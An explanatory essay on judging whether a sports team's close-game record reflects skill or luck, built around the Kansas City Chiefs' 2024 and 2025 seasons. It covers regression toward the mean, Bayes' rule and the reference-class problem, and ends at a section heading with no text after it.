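# Judging whether a record of close wins shows skill or luck

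## What a close-game record is and what skill and luck mean

The Kansas City Chiefs of the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, won 15 of their 17 regular-season games in 2024. In 2025, with the same head coach and starting quarterback, they won 6 and lost 11. The entire decline came from games decided by eight points or fewer, a gap that a single score can close. The Chiefs won all 11 of those games in 2024, then won 1 and lost 9 in 2025.

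A team's close-game record is its wins and losses in games with a small final margin. Coaches and fans often see a good one as a sign of nerve or experience, while statisticians tend to suspect luck. Usually both skill and luck contribute, and the problem is to estimate how much. Football and baseball are well suited to studying this because both sports have many decades of recorded results and their teams play the same kind of contest repeatedly.

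### The Chiefs in 2024 and 2025

| Regular season | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 15-2 | 6-11 |
| Margin of 8 points or fewer | 11-0 | 1-9 |
| Margin of 3 points or fewer | 5-0 | 1-6 |
| Margin of 9 points or more | 4-2 | 5-2 |
| Points scored | 385 | 362 |
| Points allowed | 326 | 328 |

Several of the 2024 wins were each decided by a single play. In Week 10 the Chiefs led the Denver Broncos 16-14 when Denver's kicker, Wil Lutz, tried a 35-yard field goal (a kick worth three points) at the end of the game. The Chiefs blocked it. TSN's *Assessing the Chiefs’ struggles in close games* (2025) lists other such plays from that season: a botched snap by the Las Vegas Raiders, two field goals on the final play, and a late Baltimore touchdown ruled out because the receiver's toe touched the end line. In November 2025 Lutz made a kick from the same distance against the Chiefs, and Denver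 won 22-19.

That loss left the Chiefs 0-5 in close games, after they had entered the season with a record 17 straight close-game wins. Yet compared with the same stage of 2024, they were scoring more points, allowing fewer, and doing better on turnovers.

The Chiefs outscored their opponents over the full season in both years, by 59 points in 2024 and 34 in 2025. The 2024 margin includes a 38-0 loss in a final game that didn't matter to them; without it, the margin is 97. In December 2025 their quarterback, Patrick Mahomes, tore a knee ligament, and the team lost its last three games without him. So the Chiefs probably did get worse, but the decline seems too small to explain nine fewer wins.

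### Which games count as close

A close game needs a stated cut-off, and analysts use different ones. A football touchdown is worth six points, and the scoring team can then kick for one more or try a harder play for two. A team can therefore make up at most eight points with one score, so a one-score game usually means a margin of eight or fewer. The television station KEYT uses seven because the median NFL team makes 97 percent of its one-point kicks but only 42.9 percent of its two-point tries. An eight-point deficit is therefore a good deal harder to erase than a seven-point one.

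The choice of cut-off can change a team's close-game record. The Chiefs' 2024 record is 10-0 with a cut-off of seven points and 11-1 with a cut-off of nine, which includes their 30-21 loss to Buffalo.

A game can also end with a small margin without having been close. Phil Steele (2026), who writes about college football, counts games decided by a touchdown or less as close because the losing team was usually one play from a different result. But he makes exceptions, such as when a team trailing by 13 scores a touchdown on the last play.

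Another way to measure closeness is by how long both teams still had a real chance of winning. NFL Football Operations' *In the NFL, the Fat Lady Sings the Latest* uses win probability, an estimate of each team's chance of winning from the state of the game at that moment. Midway through the fourth and last quarter, both teams' win probabilities were still between 5 and 95 percent in 62 percent of NFL games. Final margins are a cruder measure, but most of the research uses them because they are available for every season on record.

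Close games are common by either measure. In 2025, 73 of the NFL's 272 regular-season games (27 percent) were decided by three points or fewer, which tied the record. Through the first nine weeks of that season, 48 percent of games were decided by seven points or fewer, according to NFL Football Operations' *Week 10* (2025). At that rate, a team plays about eight such games a season.

Baseball's equivalent is the one-run game, decided by a single run. Baseball Prospectus, a baseball research outlet, found that 28.2 percent of major-league games from 1993 to 2011 ended that way. At that rate, a team plays about 46 one-run games in a 162-game season.

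The rules of baseball produce some one-run margins. The game ends as soon as the home team takes the lead in the ninth inning or later, often when it is one run ahead and might have scored more. Home teams won 61 percent of one-run games in those years, compared with 53 or 54 percent of all games. Going into the ninth inning, the eventual winner of a one-run game was ahead by one run in half of cases, tied in about a quarter, ahead by more but gave back part of the lead in 14 percent, and behind in 11 percent.

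### Skill and luck

Skill is the part of a performer's chance of winning that comes from the performer and would be there again if the contests were replayed. Luck is the difference between the actual result and the result expected from skill and circumstances, and it does not repeat. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin gives a similar account in *The Success Equation*, quoted in FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill*. He calls luck "a residual", meaning whatever remains after subtracting skill from the outcome.

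Isolating luck also means subtracting the effect of circumstances. A baseball team that played most of its one-run games at home should have a winning record in them even if it is no better than its opponents. Injuries and the strength of the schedule affect records in the same way. These circumstances may not last, but an observer who knows about them can allow for them in advance, so they are not luck, which nobody could have allowed for.

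Suppose a team has a 60 percent chance of winning a game, everything considered. If it wins, the result is 0.4 of a win better than expected, and if it loses, the result is 0.6 of a win worse. These differences average out over many replays, but often not over ten games.

A lucky team can also be skilled. Every NFL team is extremely good at football, and the difference between two such teams decides a game. Mauboussin calls a related idea the paradox of skill. He told Knowledge at Wharton that luck becomes more important to outcomes as skill improves. The usual explanation is that competitors become closer in ability, so chance has more effect on who wins.

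Close-game skill is an ability to win close games beyond what a team's general quality predicts. Good teams should win more than half of their close games because of their general quality. The Chiefs went 30-15 in one-score games from 2018 to 2022, and a strong team might manage a similar record without close-game skill.

### Whose skill was it when the other side's kicks went in?

Opponents' field goals are somewhat hard to classify under these definitions. Sharp Football Analysis' *The Chiefs Were Historically Unlucky in 2025* reports that opposing kickers made 31 of 32 against Kansas City that season. They missed none in the Chiefs' six losses by three points or fewer. Sharp gives the count in those losses as 20 for 20, but its game-by-game list adds up to 18, which fits the final scores. The other two may come from the three-point win over Indianapolis. Nine of the kicks were from 49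 yards or more, including a 60-yarder with seconds left that won the last game of the season for the Raiders.

An opposing kicker who makes a 60-yard field goal against the Chiefs shows great skill, and he will still have his strong leg next week. The kick counts as skill in his record, but as luck in the Chiefs' record, because they can do nothing about the ball once it is in the air and their next opponent will have a different kicker.

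NFL Football Operations' *How Luck Plays a Role in the Success of NFL Teams* (2022) also counts opponents' kicks as luck, along with passes and interceptions that opponents drop and the bounce of a fumbled ball. For each event, the league's analysts take the team's win probability after the actual outcome and subtract its average across the possible outcomes, weighted by the chance of each. In 2021 Baltimore's Justin Tucker beat Detroit with a 66-yard field goal on the final play, a kick with a 90 percent chance of missing, so it counts as 0.90 of a win in bad luck for Detroit.

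This approach accounts for good defense. A team that stops its opponent farther from the goal forces a longer kick, which has a lower chance of success. Luck is only the difference between the kick's result and that chance. The blocked kick of 2024 is harder to classify, because a block is something the defending team does. It would be odd to call it pure luck for Kansas City, but the team couldn't sensibly plan a season around getting another block at the right moment.

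The analysts also tested whether the four kinds of event they had counted as luck reflected skill, by comparing each team's figures for Weeks 1 to 9 with its figures for Weeks 10 to 17. They found no correlation for any of the four. Each team has few kicks in half a season, so they could have missed a small effect, but they would probably have seen a large one.

Opponents' perfect kicking record in those six losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because a miss in any of those games might well have turned the loss into a win and taken the game off the list. A list of narrow losses will therefore tend to contain mostly successful kicks. The season total of 31 from 32 does not have this problem. If 85 percent is an ordinary success rate, opponents should have missed about five of their 32 attempts, and they missed one. Sharp expects a return to normal to turn "many" of the one-score losses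 into wins, but four extra misses, spread over 17 games and not all at decisive moments, might add a win or two.

### Credit, quality and repetition

Arguments about close wins often go wrong because people are answering different questions. Some are asking whether the team deserved credit, others whether it was good, and others whether it will keep winning close games.

The Chiefs deserve credit for the 15 games they won in 2024 because they made the plays that won them, whatever happened in 2025. The standings rightly count a two-point win in full.

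A team's win total is a rough guide to its quality, meaning how strong it was. Before the 2025 season, Sharp Football Analysis credited the Chiefs for their 15 wins in 2024 but usefully warned that they had the lowest rate of long gains in the league, were average or worse on early downs, and depended on converting third downs. The Chiefs' 11 close wins had a combined margin of 50 points, so its headline claim that they were four points and a blocked kick away from finishing 4-13 was not a useful warning. An even split of close games is a better benchmark than reversing all 11 wins, because losing every close game is no more natural than winning every one. An even split gives the Chiefs nine or ten wins in 2024 and ten in 2025.

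Whether a team will repeat its close-game record is a forecasting question, and a good team can have an excellent season that it should not expect to match. After the 2025 season, the Chiefs' coach, Andy Reid, said of the games they had won the year before that "they flipped on us", while Mahomes blamed an inconsistent offense. Both may be right. Reid also rehired Eric Bieniemy, the offensive coordinator during the 30-15 years, and Sports Illustrated's *What History Surprisingly Says About Chiefs in One-Score Games* gave this as one reason for hope. But the 11-0 season came after Bieniemy had left. By early December 2026 the Chiefs were 9-3 overall and 3-2 in one-score games, which is close to what a sensible forecast would have allowed for.

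### The arithmetic of small records

Suppose a team has the same chance p of winning each of n games, and that one result does not affect the next. The chance of exactly k wins is

P(k wins) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n games are the wins. For a coin-flip team, with p = 0.5, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results are equally likely. Of these, 252 contain exactly five wins, so the team finishes 5-5 only about a quarter of the time. It wins seven or more in 176 of them, or 17 percent. In a league of 32 coin-flip teams, five or six would be expected to go 7-3 or better, and each would have a story about how it did so.

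The standard deviation measures how widely results typically spread around their average. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of one game, which is the average squared distance from p, is then p(1 − p). Variances of independent games add up, so n games have a variance of np(1 − p) in total wins. Dividing wins by n to get a winning percentage divides the variance by n squared, and the square root gives

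standard deviation = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

For a coin-flip team the results are:

| Games | Standard deviation of winning percentage | In wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 3.2 |
| 162 | 0.039 | 6.4 |

About two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. Over ten games, that range is four to six wins. Over a 162-game baseball season, it is roughly 75 to 87 wins, a much narrower range as a winning percentage. Halving the spread in winning percentage takes four times as many games, so a football team with ten close games would need 40, more than any team plays in a season.

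The formula is approximate for real teams, whose chances of winning change with the opponent and the venue. This variation makes the true spread slightly smaller than the formula gives, but the difference is minor for evenly matched games. The exact value of p also matters little. At p = 0.6, the spread for ten games is 0.155.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, such as teams' close-game percentages in one season and the next. Each team's figure is first converted to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that season's league average. The correlation is the average, over all teams, of the product of each team's two converted figures. It ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that if each team is plotted as a point, with one season on each axis, the points lie exactly on a rising line. A correlation of 0 means that a straight line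 doesn't help predict one season's figures from the other's. If the correlation is 0.3 and a team is one standard deviation above average in the first season, the best straight-line prediction is that it will be 0.3 standard deviations above average in the second.

The correlation for the league has to be calculated from every team's record, not just those at the top of one year's table. Sports Illustrated lists the five best one-score records of 2024, and all five teams did worse in 2025: Kansas City fell from 1.000 to .100, Minnesota from .900 to .556, Philadelphia from .800 to .667, Detroit from .778 to .375 and Seattle from .750 to .667. Even after falling, Philadelphia and Seattle tied for seventh of 32. Denver rose from .143 to .846, and its 11 one-score wins tied the Chiefs' record, as CBS Sports' *Our favorite 60 stats entering Super Bowl 60* notes.

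## Why extreme records are followed by less extreme ones

The five teams with the best one-score records of 2024 all did worse in 2025. Regression toward the mean accounts for all five declines, while an aging quarterback or a new coordinator would explain only one team's. Regression toward the mean is the tendency of performers picked for an extreme result to be less extreme, on average, when measured again. It happens whenever luck played some part in the first result, even if the performers haven't changed.

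### A league of equal teams

Return to the league of 32 coin-flip teams, each playing ten close games a season. Someone still has to finish on top. A given team wins eight or more with a probability of 56 in 1,024, or 5.5 percent, so the chance that all 32 teams fall short of eight is (968/1,024)^32, about 17 percent. In roughly five seasons out of six, then, at least one team goes 8-2 or better. Some team goes 9-1 or better in 29 percent of seasons, and the best record averages 8.2 wins. (These figures treat the teams' records as independent. In a real league one team's win is another's loss, which changes them slightly.)

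The following season, the 8-2 team plays ten more coin-flip games and should expect to win five. It has a 94.5 percent chance of doing worse than before, a 4.4 percent chance of matching its record and a 1.1 percent chance of beating it. A 2-8 team has the same 94.5 percent chance of doing better, even though neither team has changed.

### Splitting a record into skill and luck

Real teams differ in skill, so their records should fall only part of the way back. A little algebra gives the fraction. Let X be a team's observed winning percentage in close games, S its skill and L its luck, and assume that circumstances such as schedule and venue are the same for everyone:

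X = S + L

Luck averages zero and is unrelated to skill, so the two variances add up:

Var(X) = Var(S) + Var(L)

The best straight-line prediction of skill from the record has a slope equal to the covariance of S and X divided by the variance of X. (The covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means.) Since luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance of S with S + L is just the variance of S. The slope is therefore

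R = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(L))

This is the reliability, the share of the variance in records that comes from differences in skill. With μ for the group's average record, the prediction is

expected skill = μ + R × (X − μ)

If skill stays the same, next season's record is S plus new luck that averages zero, so the same formula also gives next season's expected record. The correlation between the two seasons' records is then also R. In the league of equal teams, R is 0 and every team's expected record is the mean. Without luck, R would be 1 and every record would repeat exactly.

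For a case in between, suppose half the teams win 60 percent of their close games in the long run and the other half win 40 percent. Each team's skill is 0.1 from the average, so the variance of skill is 0.01. The variance of luck over ten games is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. R is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.024) = 0.29. An 8-2 team's record is 0.3 above the average, so its expected skill is 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.3 = 0.588. Of its three wins above average, about 0.9 came from skill and 2.1 from luck.

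This league is simple enough to check the formula by direct counting. A 60 percent team goes 8-2 in 12.1 percent of seasons and a 40 percent team in 1.1 percent, so 92 percent of 8-2 teams are 60 percent teams. The average skill of all 8-2 teams is 0.584, very close to the formula's figure.

| Record this season | Expected wins next season, equal teams | Expected wins, 60/40 league (exact) | Expected wins, 60/40 league (formula) |
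|---|---|---|---|
| 10-0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 8-2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 5-5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2-8 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The formula's estimate is too high at 10-0 because no team in this league is better than 60 percent. The formula is exact when skill and luck both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Otherwise it gives the best straight-line estimate, which can be off at the extremes. The 8-2 row shows that a team can be both good and lucky. Nearly all of those teams are good, but on average they still drop by more than two wins.

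For a rough idea of the size of R in practice, the economist Gary Smith, in Mind Matters' *What the Luck?*, correlated teams' winning percentages in the earlier and later parts of a season, counting all games and not just close ones. The correlation was 0.59 in major-league baseball in 2023, 0.36 in professional basketball in 2023-24 and 0.32 in the NFL in 2023. With a correlation of 0.32, a football team that starts 7-2 should expect to win about 5.3 of its next nine. These are single seasons with about 30 teams each, so the correlations could easily be off by 0.15. (Smith compares the first nine NFL games with the last nine, but teams play only 17, so he may have counted one game twice.)

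Some performers hardly regress. Smith wrote in 2024 that the swimmer Katie Ledecky had not lost a 1,500-meter freestyle race in 14 years. Her margins were so large that ordinary luck could not change who won.

### Galton's families

The idea comes from the study of heredity. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of about 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. He found that children differed from this average by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did. If a couple's mid-parent height was three inches above average, their children were typically two inches above average. He had seen the same pattern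 years earlier in plant seeds.

Galton explained this by ancestry. A child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more remote ancestors, who are average as a group, and he compared their effect to pouring water into wine. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it would shrink differences in height by a third with every generation. After five generations only 13 percent of the original spread would be left, and everyone in Victorian England would have been about the same height.

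Galton's own table contained evidence against a force pulling children toward the average. When he started from tall men and looked back at their parents, he found that the mid-parents were only one-third as far from average as the men were. Parents do not inherit anything from their children, so dilution cannot explain this. As Galton recognized, people near the average are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of very exceptional ones. Similarly, a league may have many ordinary teams that could get lucky and few great ones, so a great record often belongs to an ordinary team.

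The two fractions differ only because a mid-parent is an average of two people, so mid-parent heights vary less than individual heights by a factor of the square root of two. With heights converted to standard deviations, the regression is about 0.47 in both directions. Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, plotted the data both ways and remarked that students assume the backward version is wrong when they first see it.

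Extreme close-game records also tend to be preceded by less extreme ones. Denver's excellent one-score record in 2025 followed a very poor one in 2024. One team proves little, but the same math applies in both directions because a correlation does not depend on which season comes first. Teams chosen for their best season will, on average, have had less extreme records both the year before and the year after. A chart centered on that season will therefore show a rise and a fall even if the teams never changed. Complacency after success might explain the fall, but not the lower record beforehand.

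### Praise, blame and flight training

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes a flight school whose instructors had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed maneuver. After some experience, the instructors objected that trainees praised highly for a difficult maneuver usually did worse on the next try, and they concluded that praise did harm.

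The instructors had observed a real pattern. A trainee's performance varies from one attempt to the next, and real progress between two attempts is slow. An exceptionally good attempt is therefore likely to be followed by a worse one, whatever the instructor says. An exceptionally bad attempt is likely to be followed by a better one, which makes criticism look effective. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that, because people tend to reward good behavior and punish bad behavior, regression alone means they are usually rewarded for punishing others and punished for rewarding them.

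The instructors could not tell from their experience whether praise helped or harmed, because they would have seen the same drop if it had no effect. They needed a comparison, such as equally good maneuvers that nobody praised.

Kahneman and Tversky put the case to graduate students in psychology who had studied regression, but none of them suggested it as the explanation. They proposed that praise might not work on pilots or might make them overconfident, and some doubted that the instructors had judged correctly. Another question asked the students to estimate the true IQ of a randomly chosen person who had scored 140 on a test that included random error. Of 108 students, 73 gave a range centered on 140, as if good and bad luck were equally likely in such a high score. If the test's reliability were 0.9 and the population average 100, the best estimate would be 136.

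Experience did not help much either. Officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer training. They all knew that such predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the outcome, so their predictions should have varied much less than the actual grades. But the two distributions were nearly the same, except that the officers predicted too few failures. Someone who predicts another 11-0 season for a team that has just gone 11-0 makes the same error.

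Sports executives are in much the same position as the instructors. Suppose an owner in the league of equal teams fires the coach after a 2-8 record in close games. The team has a 94.5 percent chance of improving on that record, the same chance it would have had under the old coach.

Doctors can also mistake this effect for real improvement. Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 untreated people, with a correlation of just under 0.8 between the readings. The average stayed at about 90, but the 285 people with high first readings, above 95, averaged more than two points lower the second time. The formula predicts about this drop, since these people start roughly ten points above the average and should lose about a fifth of that. A doctor who called back only these patients would see an improvement, because those whose readings had gone from normal to high would not be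 called back.

Senn recommends using a control group chosen in the same way, since it regresses by the same amount. Researchers still neglect the problem. Gelman (2018) shared a letter in *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people* objecting that a study had concluded a health program for older women worked without allowing for regression.

### Secrist's converging businesses

The most laborious version of the mistake is probably *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933) by Horace Secrist, a professor of economics and statistics at Northwestern University. Secrist and his assistants spent a decade collecting figures on department stores and firms in dozens of other trades. He grouped the firms by their first-year results and tracked each group's average. The best groups declined and the worst improved, so the averages converged. Secrist argued that competition was pushing American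 business toward mediocrity and recommended that the government protect the better firms.

The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book that year. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, Milton Friedman (1992) quotes the review's central point that the lines would have moved apart if Secrist had grouped the same firms by their results in the last year. Real convergence would appear as a steady fall in the variance among individual firms, which group averages could not reveal.

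Secrist replied that readers had misunderstood him. Hotelling (1934) answered with a short theorem, and compared establishing it with piles of business data to "proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns". The theorem applies when the overall variance stays constant and the correlation between successive years is r. If firms are sorted into narrow groups by their first-year results, the variance among the group averages falls to r² times its original value by the next year. The rest of the variance is now inside the groups, whose members started out alike and have since spread apart.

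With a correlation of 0.3 between one year's close-game records and the next year's, the variance among the group averages falls to 9 percent of its first-year value. If NFL teams are grouped by their 2024 close-game records, the group averages can move closer together in 2025 without the league becoming more equal, because other teams take over the extreme places. Denver won 11 one-score games in 2025, matching the Chiefs' total from 2024. Similarly, unusually tall people keep appearing among the children of parents of ordinary height.

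Sometimes a spread really does shrink. Friedman's example is a book and a review of it, in which distinguished economists took the faster growth of initially less productive countries as evidence of convergence. When he plotted the growth rates against productivity in 1979 instead of 1950, the pattern disappeared except for Japan and the United States. The spread among the countries had in fact narrowed, so the economists were right about convergence, but much of their evidence was bad.

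Friedman credits Moses Abramovitz with the qualification that comparing variances works only if luck contributes equally in both years. This matters for sports because if NFL teams played 12 close games in one season and eight in another, their winning percentages would probably vary less in the first season, even if their skills hadn't changed.

### Why a lucky team is not due to lose

In 1913 a roulette wheel in Monte Carlo landed on black 26 times in a row. Gamblers who think red is due after such a run commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance compensates for earlier results. Regression toward the mean sounds similar, but it involves no such compensation.

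If a coin-flip team starts 10-0, its expected record over the next ten games is 5-5. Someone who believes the gambler's fallacy would expect mostly losses, to even things out. A 5-5 stretch would take the team to 15-5 and lower its winning percentage from 1.000 to .750. After another 100 games split evenly, it would be 65-55, or .542. It would still have five more wins than an even record, as it did after ten games, but those five wins would be a much smaller share of the total.

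The two ideas differ even more for a team with some skill. An unbeaten start is evidence of skill, so the team's expected record from then on is better than average. Someone who bets against it at even odds, believing its luck must turn, will lose money on average.

### Telling regression from real decline

Teams also get worse as players age, get hurt or leave, and as opponents learn to stop a tactic that worked. The formula for next season's record assumes that skill has stayed the same, so any real decline adds to the regression.

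The league's season-to-season correlation does not separate luck from changes in skill. If skill in one season has a correlation of c with skill in the next, and the overall spreads stay the same, then the correlation between the records is R × c, where R is the reliability. A league with a reliability of 0.5 and a skill correlation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.4 between records, as does a league with a reliability of 0.4 and skill that never changes. The leaders regress equally in both leagues, but in the first, part of the regression reflects real changes in skill, since some of the best teams lost players or form while others gained them. As Kahneman and Tversky put it, explaining regression amounts to explaining why a correlation is less than one, and luck is only one possible reason.

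So a drop after a great season does not prove that the team was lucky or that it has declined. The drop has to be compared with the usual one. If teams that go 8-2 in close games typically win 5.5 of ten the next year, a fall to five or six wins needs no special explanation. There would be good reason to suspect decline if the team won fewer than that and also did worse on a measure that depends less on a few late plays, such as the difference between points scored and allowed over the whole season.

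### How far a record should fall

Because R lies between 0 and 1, a team's expected record lies between its last record and the mean of its group, so a winning team's expected record can fall as far as the mean but not below it. Which group to use is a separate problem.

Some teams do fall past the average. In the league of equal teams, 38 percent of the teams that go 8-2 have a losing record the next year, and about as many have a winning record again. The losing records come from new bad luck, unconnected with the earlier good luck.

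Regression explains only part of a fall from 10-0 to 1-9. If the team has a 50 percent chance of winning each game, regression accounts for five of the nine lost wins. The other four put the team 2.5 standard deviations below its expected five wins, and the chance of winning one game or none is 1.1 percent. For a better team, with a 60 percent chance of winning each game, regression accounts for only four of the lost wins, and the chance of going 1-9 or worse is under 0.2 percent. Similarly, regression explains only about half of the Chiefs' fall from 11-0 to 1-9. The rest must have come from some mixture of new bad luck, harder circumstances and a weaker team.

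## Which group a team should be compared with

An extreme close-game record should fall back toward the average of the team's group, but every team belongs to many groups, and their averages differ. NFL teams as a whole win exactly half of their close games, ties aside, because each game has one winner and one loser, but good teams win more than half. The choice of group therefore affects both the forecast for a team that has just gone 9-2 in close games and the conclusion about whether it has any skill at winning them.

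### Starting from the base rate

Suppose 5 percent of teams are skilled at close games and win 65 percent of them in the long run, while the other 95 percent of teams win half. The 5 percent is the base rate, meaning how common the skill is before anything is known about a particular team. If a team goes 9-2 in close games, how likely is it to have the skill?

Imagine 1,000 teams, 50 gifted and 950 ordinary, each playing 11 close games. There are 55 ways to place two losses among 11 games, so a gifted team goes 9-2 with a probability of 55 × 0.65^9 × 0.35^2 = 0.140. About 7 of the 50 do it. For an ordinary team the probability is only 55 × 0.5^11 = 0.027, but there are 950 of them, so about 25 or 26 do it. Of the 32 or 33 teams that finish 9-2, then, only 7 are gifted. Bayes' rule expresses the same count as a formula:

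P(gifted | 9-2) = (0.05 × 0.140) / (0.05 × 0.140 + 0.95 × 0.027) = 0.21

A gifted team is five times as likely as an ordinary one to go 9-2, but there are 19 ordinary teams for every gifted one, so the number is much lower than many people would guess. Each win multiplies the odds that the team is gifted by 0.65/0.5 = 1.3, and each loss multiplies them by 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Nine wins and two losses multiply them by 5.2, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into about 1 to 3.7.

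The answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Close-game record | Chance of being gifted, base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-2 | 5% | 21% | 57% |
| 10-1 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 11-0 | 15% | 49% | 82% |

If 5 percent of teams have a gift for winning close games, even an 11-0 record leaves the chance that a team has it slightly below half. Two 9-2 seasons in a row would raise the chance to 59 percent, provided that the gift lasts from one season to the next. After a single 9-2 season, the chance is 21 percent, so the team should expect to win 0.21 × 0.65 + 0.79 × 0.5, or 53 percent, of its next close games.

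The 21 percent is also a base rate, but for the narrower group of teams that have gone 9-2. Anyone who starts from it has already used the record and can't count it again as evidence.

### The reference-class problem

The 5 percent is an invented figure. A real base rate has to come from counting cases in a reference class, the group whose record we use to set expectations for the case at hand. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed the resulting ambiguity in 1949 as the problem of the reference class, which is still its name.

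Before the 2025 season, the Chiefs could have been compared with three groups. The broadest was all NFL teams, which win half of their close games. A narrower one was Chiefs teams with Andy Reid as coach and Patrick Mahomes at quarterback, which went 30-15 (.667) in one-score games from 2018 to 2022. The narrowest was the team that had just gone 11-0 in close games. For the ten close games the Chiefs played in 2025, these groups imply 5, 6.7 and 10 wins, but the Chiefs won only one. All three estimates were too high, and a single season is a poor guide to which group was the right one to use.

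Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with adequate statistics. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), a paper on programming a computer to follow rules of this kind, applies the idea to a team's chance of winning. If the team is on a winning streak, for example, the forecaster should narrow the sample further. But the narrowest class may have no statistics, and often there is no single narrowest class, because two classes overlap and neither contains the other.

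Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate overlapping classes with a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent judged by the whole crowd, 10 percent judged by the Scouts and 33 percent judged by the Canadians. Real cases can rarely be settled from the numbers alone, but this one can. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so Alfred must have paid and been counted in both groups.

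Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this difficulty affects the other main accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. Even accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief face it, unless they offer too little guidance for anyone to know what to expect. His remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. The Chiefs' chance of winning a close game is then always relative to a condition, such as their being an NFL team or Mahomes playing. This removes the contradiction, since each number is the chance under a different condition, but a bookmaker still has to choose which number to post.

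*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a problem. A forecasting method is calibrated on a set of cases if its forecasts match the results, so that teams given a 60 percent chance win about 60 percent of the time. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, and a forecaster can choose one that is calibrated on the sets of interest. This is sensible advice, but someone still has to decide which sets those are. An owner thinking of firing a coach, for example, cares about a different set than someone who bets on every game in the league.

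### Broad classes and narrow ones

A broad comparison group provides plenty of data but may fit the team badly. Narrowing the group improves the fit but leaves so few games that luck dominates the average. Roth and Tolbert give the example of a life insurer, which would find nobody in its files identical to a new applicant. The insurer has to compare the applicant with people who differ in some respects, and there are many ways to choose those people.

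A rough calculation shows how much more accurate the broad class, here the whole league, can be than a team's own record. Suppose teams' true close-game rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around the league's .500. Predicting .500 for every team will then typically be off by about 0.05, while using a team's own record over ten close games will typically be off by 0.158, the standard deviation of luck in a sample of that size. The team's own record becomes as accurate as the league average only after 100 close games. An NFL team that plays eight a season needs more than 12 years to play that many, and by then it will have changed its quarterback and probably its coach.

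With a hierarchical model, an analyst doesn't have to choose between the two. The model groups games by team season, seasons by coach and coaches by league, and estimates how much true rates vary at each level. It then moves each average toward the average of the level above, with larger adjustments for averages based on fewer games.

If a coach's teams have gone 30-15 in close games and coaches' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.04, the variance of skill is 0.0016 and the variance of luck over 45 games is about 0.25/45 = 0.0056. The reliability R is then 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0056) = 0.22, and the estimate for the coach is .500 + 0.22 × .167 = .537. The model would therefore regress the coach's next team toward .537 rather than .500 or .667. The 0.04 is only an illustration, and in practice it has to be estimated from the records of many coaches. If coaches differ very little,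 the model's estimate for each coach will be close to the league average.

The analyst still has to choose the levels, and could have grouped the seasons by quarterback instead. Roth and Tolbert argue that this choice matters less when someone is making many predictions. Suppose one formula relies on coaches and another on quarterbacks, and they give different forecasts for many teams. The analyst can collect all the teams for which the coach formula gives the higher forecast and compare each formula's average forecast with the teams' average result. The two averages differ, so they can't both match the result, and at least one formula needs correcting. Repeating this process removes the large, frequent differences between the formulas, but it can't settle an argument about one team in one season.

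### Inside and outside views

Psychologists have also studied whether people use a reference class at all. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view, in which a forecaster predicts from the plans and details of the case at hand. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at what happened in a class of similar cases.

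In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the idea to a team he led in the 1970s, which was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculums, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years, but he hadn't connected it with their project. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

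Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that forecasters should start with the base rate, which is the prediction to make when they know only a case's category, and then adjust it for what else they know about the case. If all we know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, the best guess at her height is the average for women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team, we should raise the guess.

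Someone taking an inside view of the Chiefs in the summer of 2025 would have considered Mahomes's calm in the last two minutes, Reid's long experience and the blocked kick against Denver. All of that was true, and some of it was probably relevant. Someone taking an outside view would have started with how other teams did after a season with a superb record in close games, then decided how much to adjust for Mahomes and Reid.

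### Choosing the class that suits the argument

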